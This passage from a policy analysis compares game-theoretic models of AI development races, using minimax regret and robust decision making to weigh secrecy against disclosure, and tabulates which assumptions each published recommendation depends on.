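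The threshold is 50 percent only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and above it each country prefers to pause as long as the other does. The algebra therefore shows that Ash's argument depended on an assumption about how bad doom would be. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, although fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. That fear matters only if a country doubts that the other will pause.

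Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing also make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

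The economist Dani Rodrik told Prospect that economic models are useful as long as users remember that each is "a model, not the model". Each model captures one of many causal effects and is most useful where that effect dominates. Nobody knows which effect dominates in AI races, so an adviser needs a way to choose a policy when credible models disagree.

### Choosing when models disagree

One approach is to give each model a probability and average the results. In the 2013 model, private information was slightly safer than public in one two-team race (a disaster risk of 0.50 against 0.52) and more dangerous in another (0.78 against 0.67). Making information public gives the lower average risk unless the first race has a probability above about 85 percent. But there have been no races to AGI from which to estimate these probabilities. Counting the papers that support each model would favour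 models that borrow from one another.

Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. An option's regret in a given setting is how much worse it turns out than the best option in that setting. The adviser finds each option's largest regret across the settings and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Setting | Risk if private | Risk if public | Regret of secrecy | Regret of disclosure |
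|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *μ* 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Enmity 0.5, *μ* 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The rule favours disclosure, but adding one more setting can reverse that result. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 3, the risk is 0.15 under secrecy and 0.30 under disclosure. This raises the largest regret of disclosure to 0.15, so the rule then favours secrecy.

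A sweep over all the settings for two teams again favours disclosure. Its regret never exceeds 0.15, while the regret of secrecy passes 0.5 when enmity is very low. For example, with an enmity of 0.1 and a *μ* of 0.5, the risk is 0.70 if capabilities are private and 0.19 if they are public. But if the adviser rules out an enmity below 0.5, both options have a largest regret of about 0.15, so comparing them by this measure doesn't favour either. The choice then depends on whether developers might be only mildly hostile to each other, which can't be determined from the model.

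Even the full sweep tests only one structure, in which the highest score always wins and each team chooses once. Adding luck can make secrecy the safer option, as it did in the race where secrecy and disclosure were equally risky without it. When other models are added to the table, "disclosure" can mean either learning a rival's capability before the race or seeing its new capabilities during it, so an adviser has to decide which policy is under discussion before comparing regrets.

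Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems like this. Analysts test a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, which can come from different models. They then search the results for the conditions that best separate the policy's failures from its successes. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, or add a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, and test it again. People who disagree about the future can still use the results, because they don't have to agree on a single set of probabilities.

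In Sytsma's simulations of competing blocs, for example, the trailing bloc's countermeasures usually worked when a technological lead didn't reinforce itself and usually failed when it did. A government considering countermeasures would therefore know to track whether leads in AI are compounding. The method still depends on which models the analysts include. If none of them includes the possibility that developers cheat on an agreement, the search can't identify cheating as a cause of failure.

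### What an adviser should report

An adviser can report the most important conditions in three short entries: the assumption the result depends on, the range over which it was tested, and a change that reverses the result.

| Advice | Assumption that carries it | Range tested | Change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have fewer firms (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | The industry's total resources are fixed | Different numbers of firms | The danger depends only on the most reckless firm, as in Polborn's model |
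| Agree on a moratorium (Roussel and colleagues) | States can only pause completely or race at a 15% risk | Various leads, with two levels of luck and two sizes of prize | States can break the pause in small ways without detection, and a disaster is less than 4 times as bad as victory is good |
| Don't hold back unless the rival does (Abraham and colleagues) | Both countries pay the cost if either accelerates | Any positive cost, if being first pays more and acceleration improves the odds | Only an accelerated winner causes harm, and the harm is very large |
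| Keep capabilities private (Armstrong and colleagues) | Losing is nearly as bad as a disaster | All values of *μ*, and enmity up to 1 | Enmity and *μ* are both low |

The range can make a result look more robust than it is. Abraham and colleagues' algebra covers every positive cost, but all of those cases share the assumption in the second column. The last column is more useful to an official, who can ask whether the change has already happened or whether a policy could bring it about. If an adviser doesn't know of any change that would reverse the result, the entry should list the structural changes that have been tried, so that the official can tell whether anyone looked.
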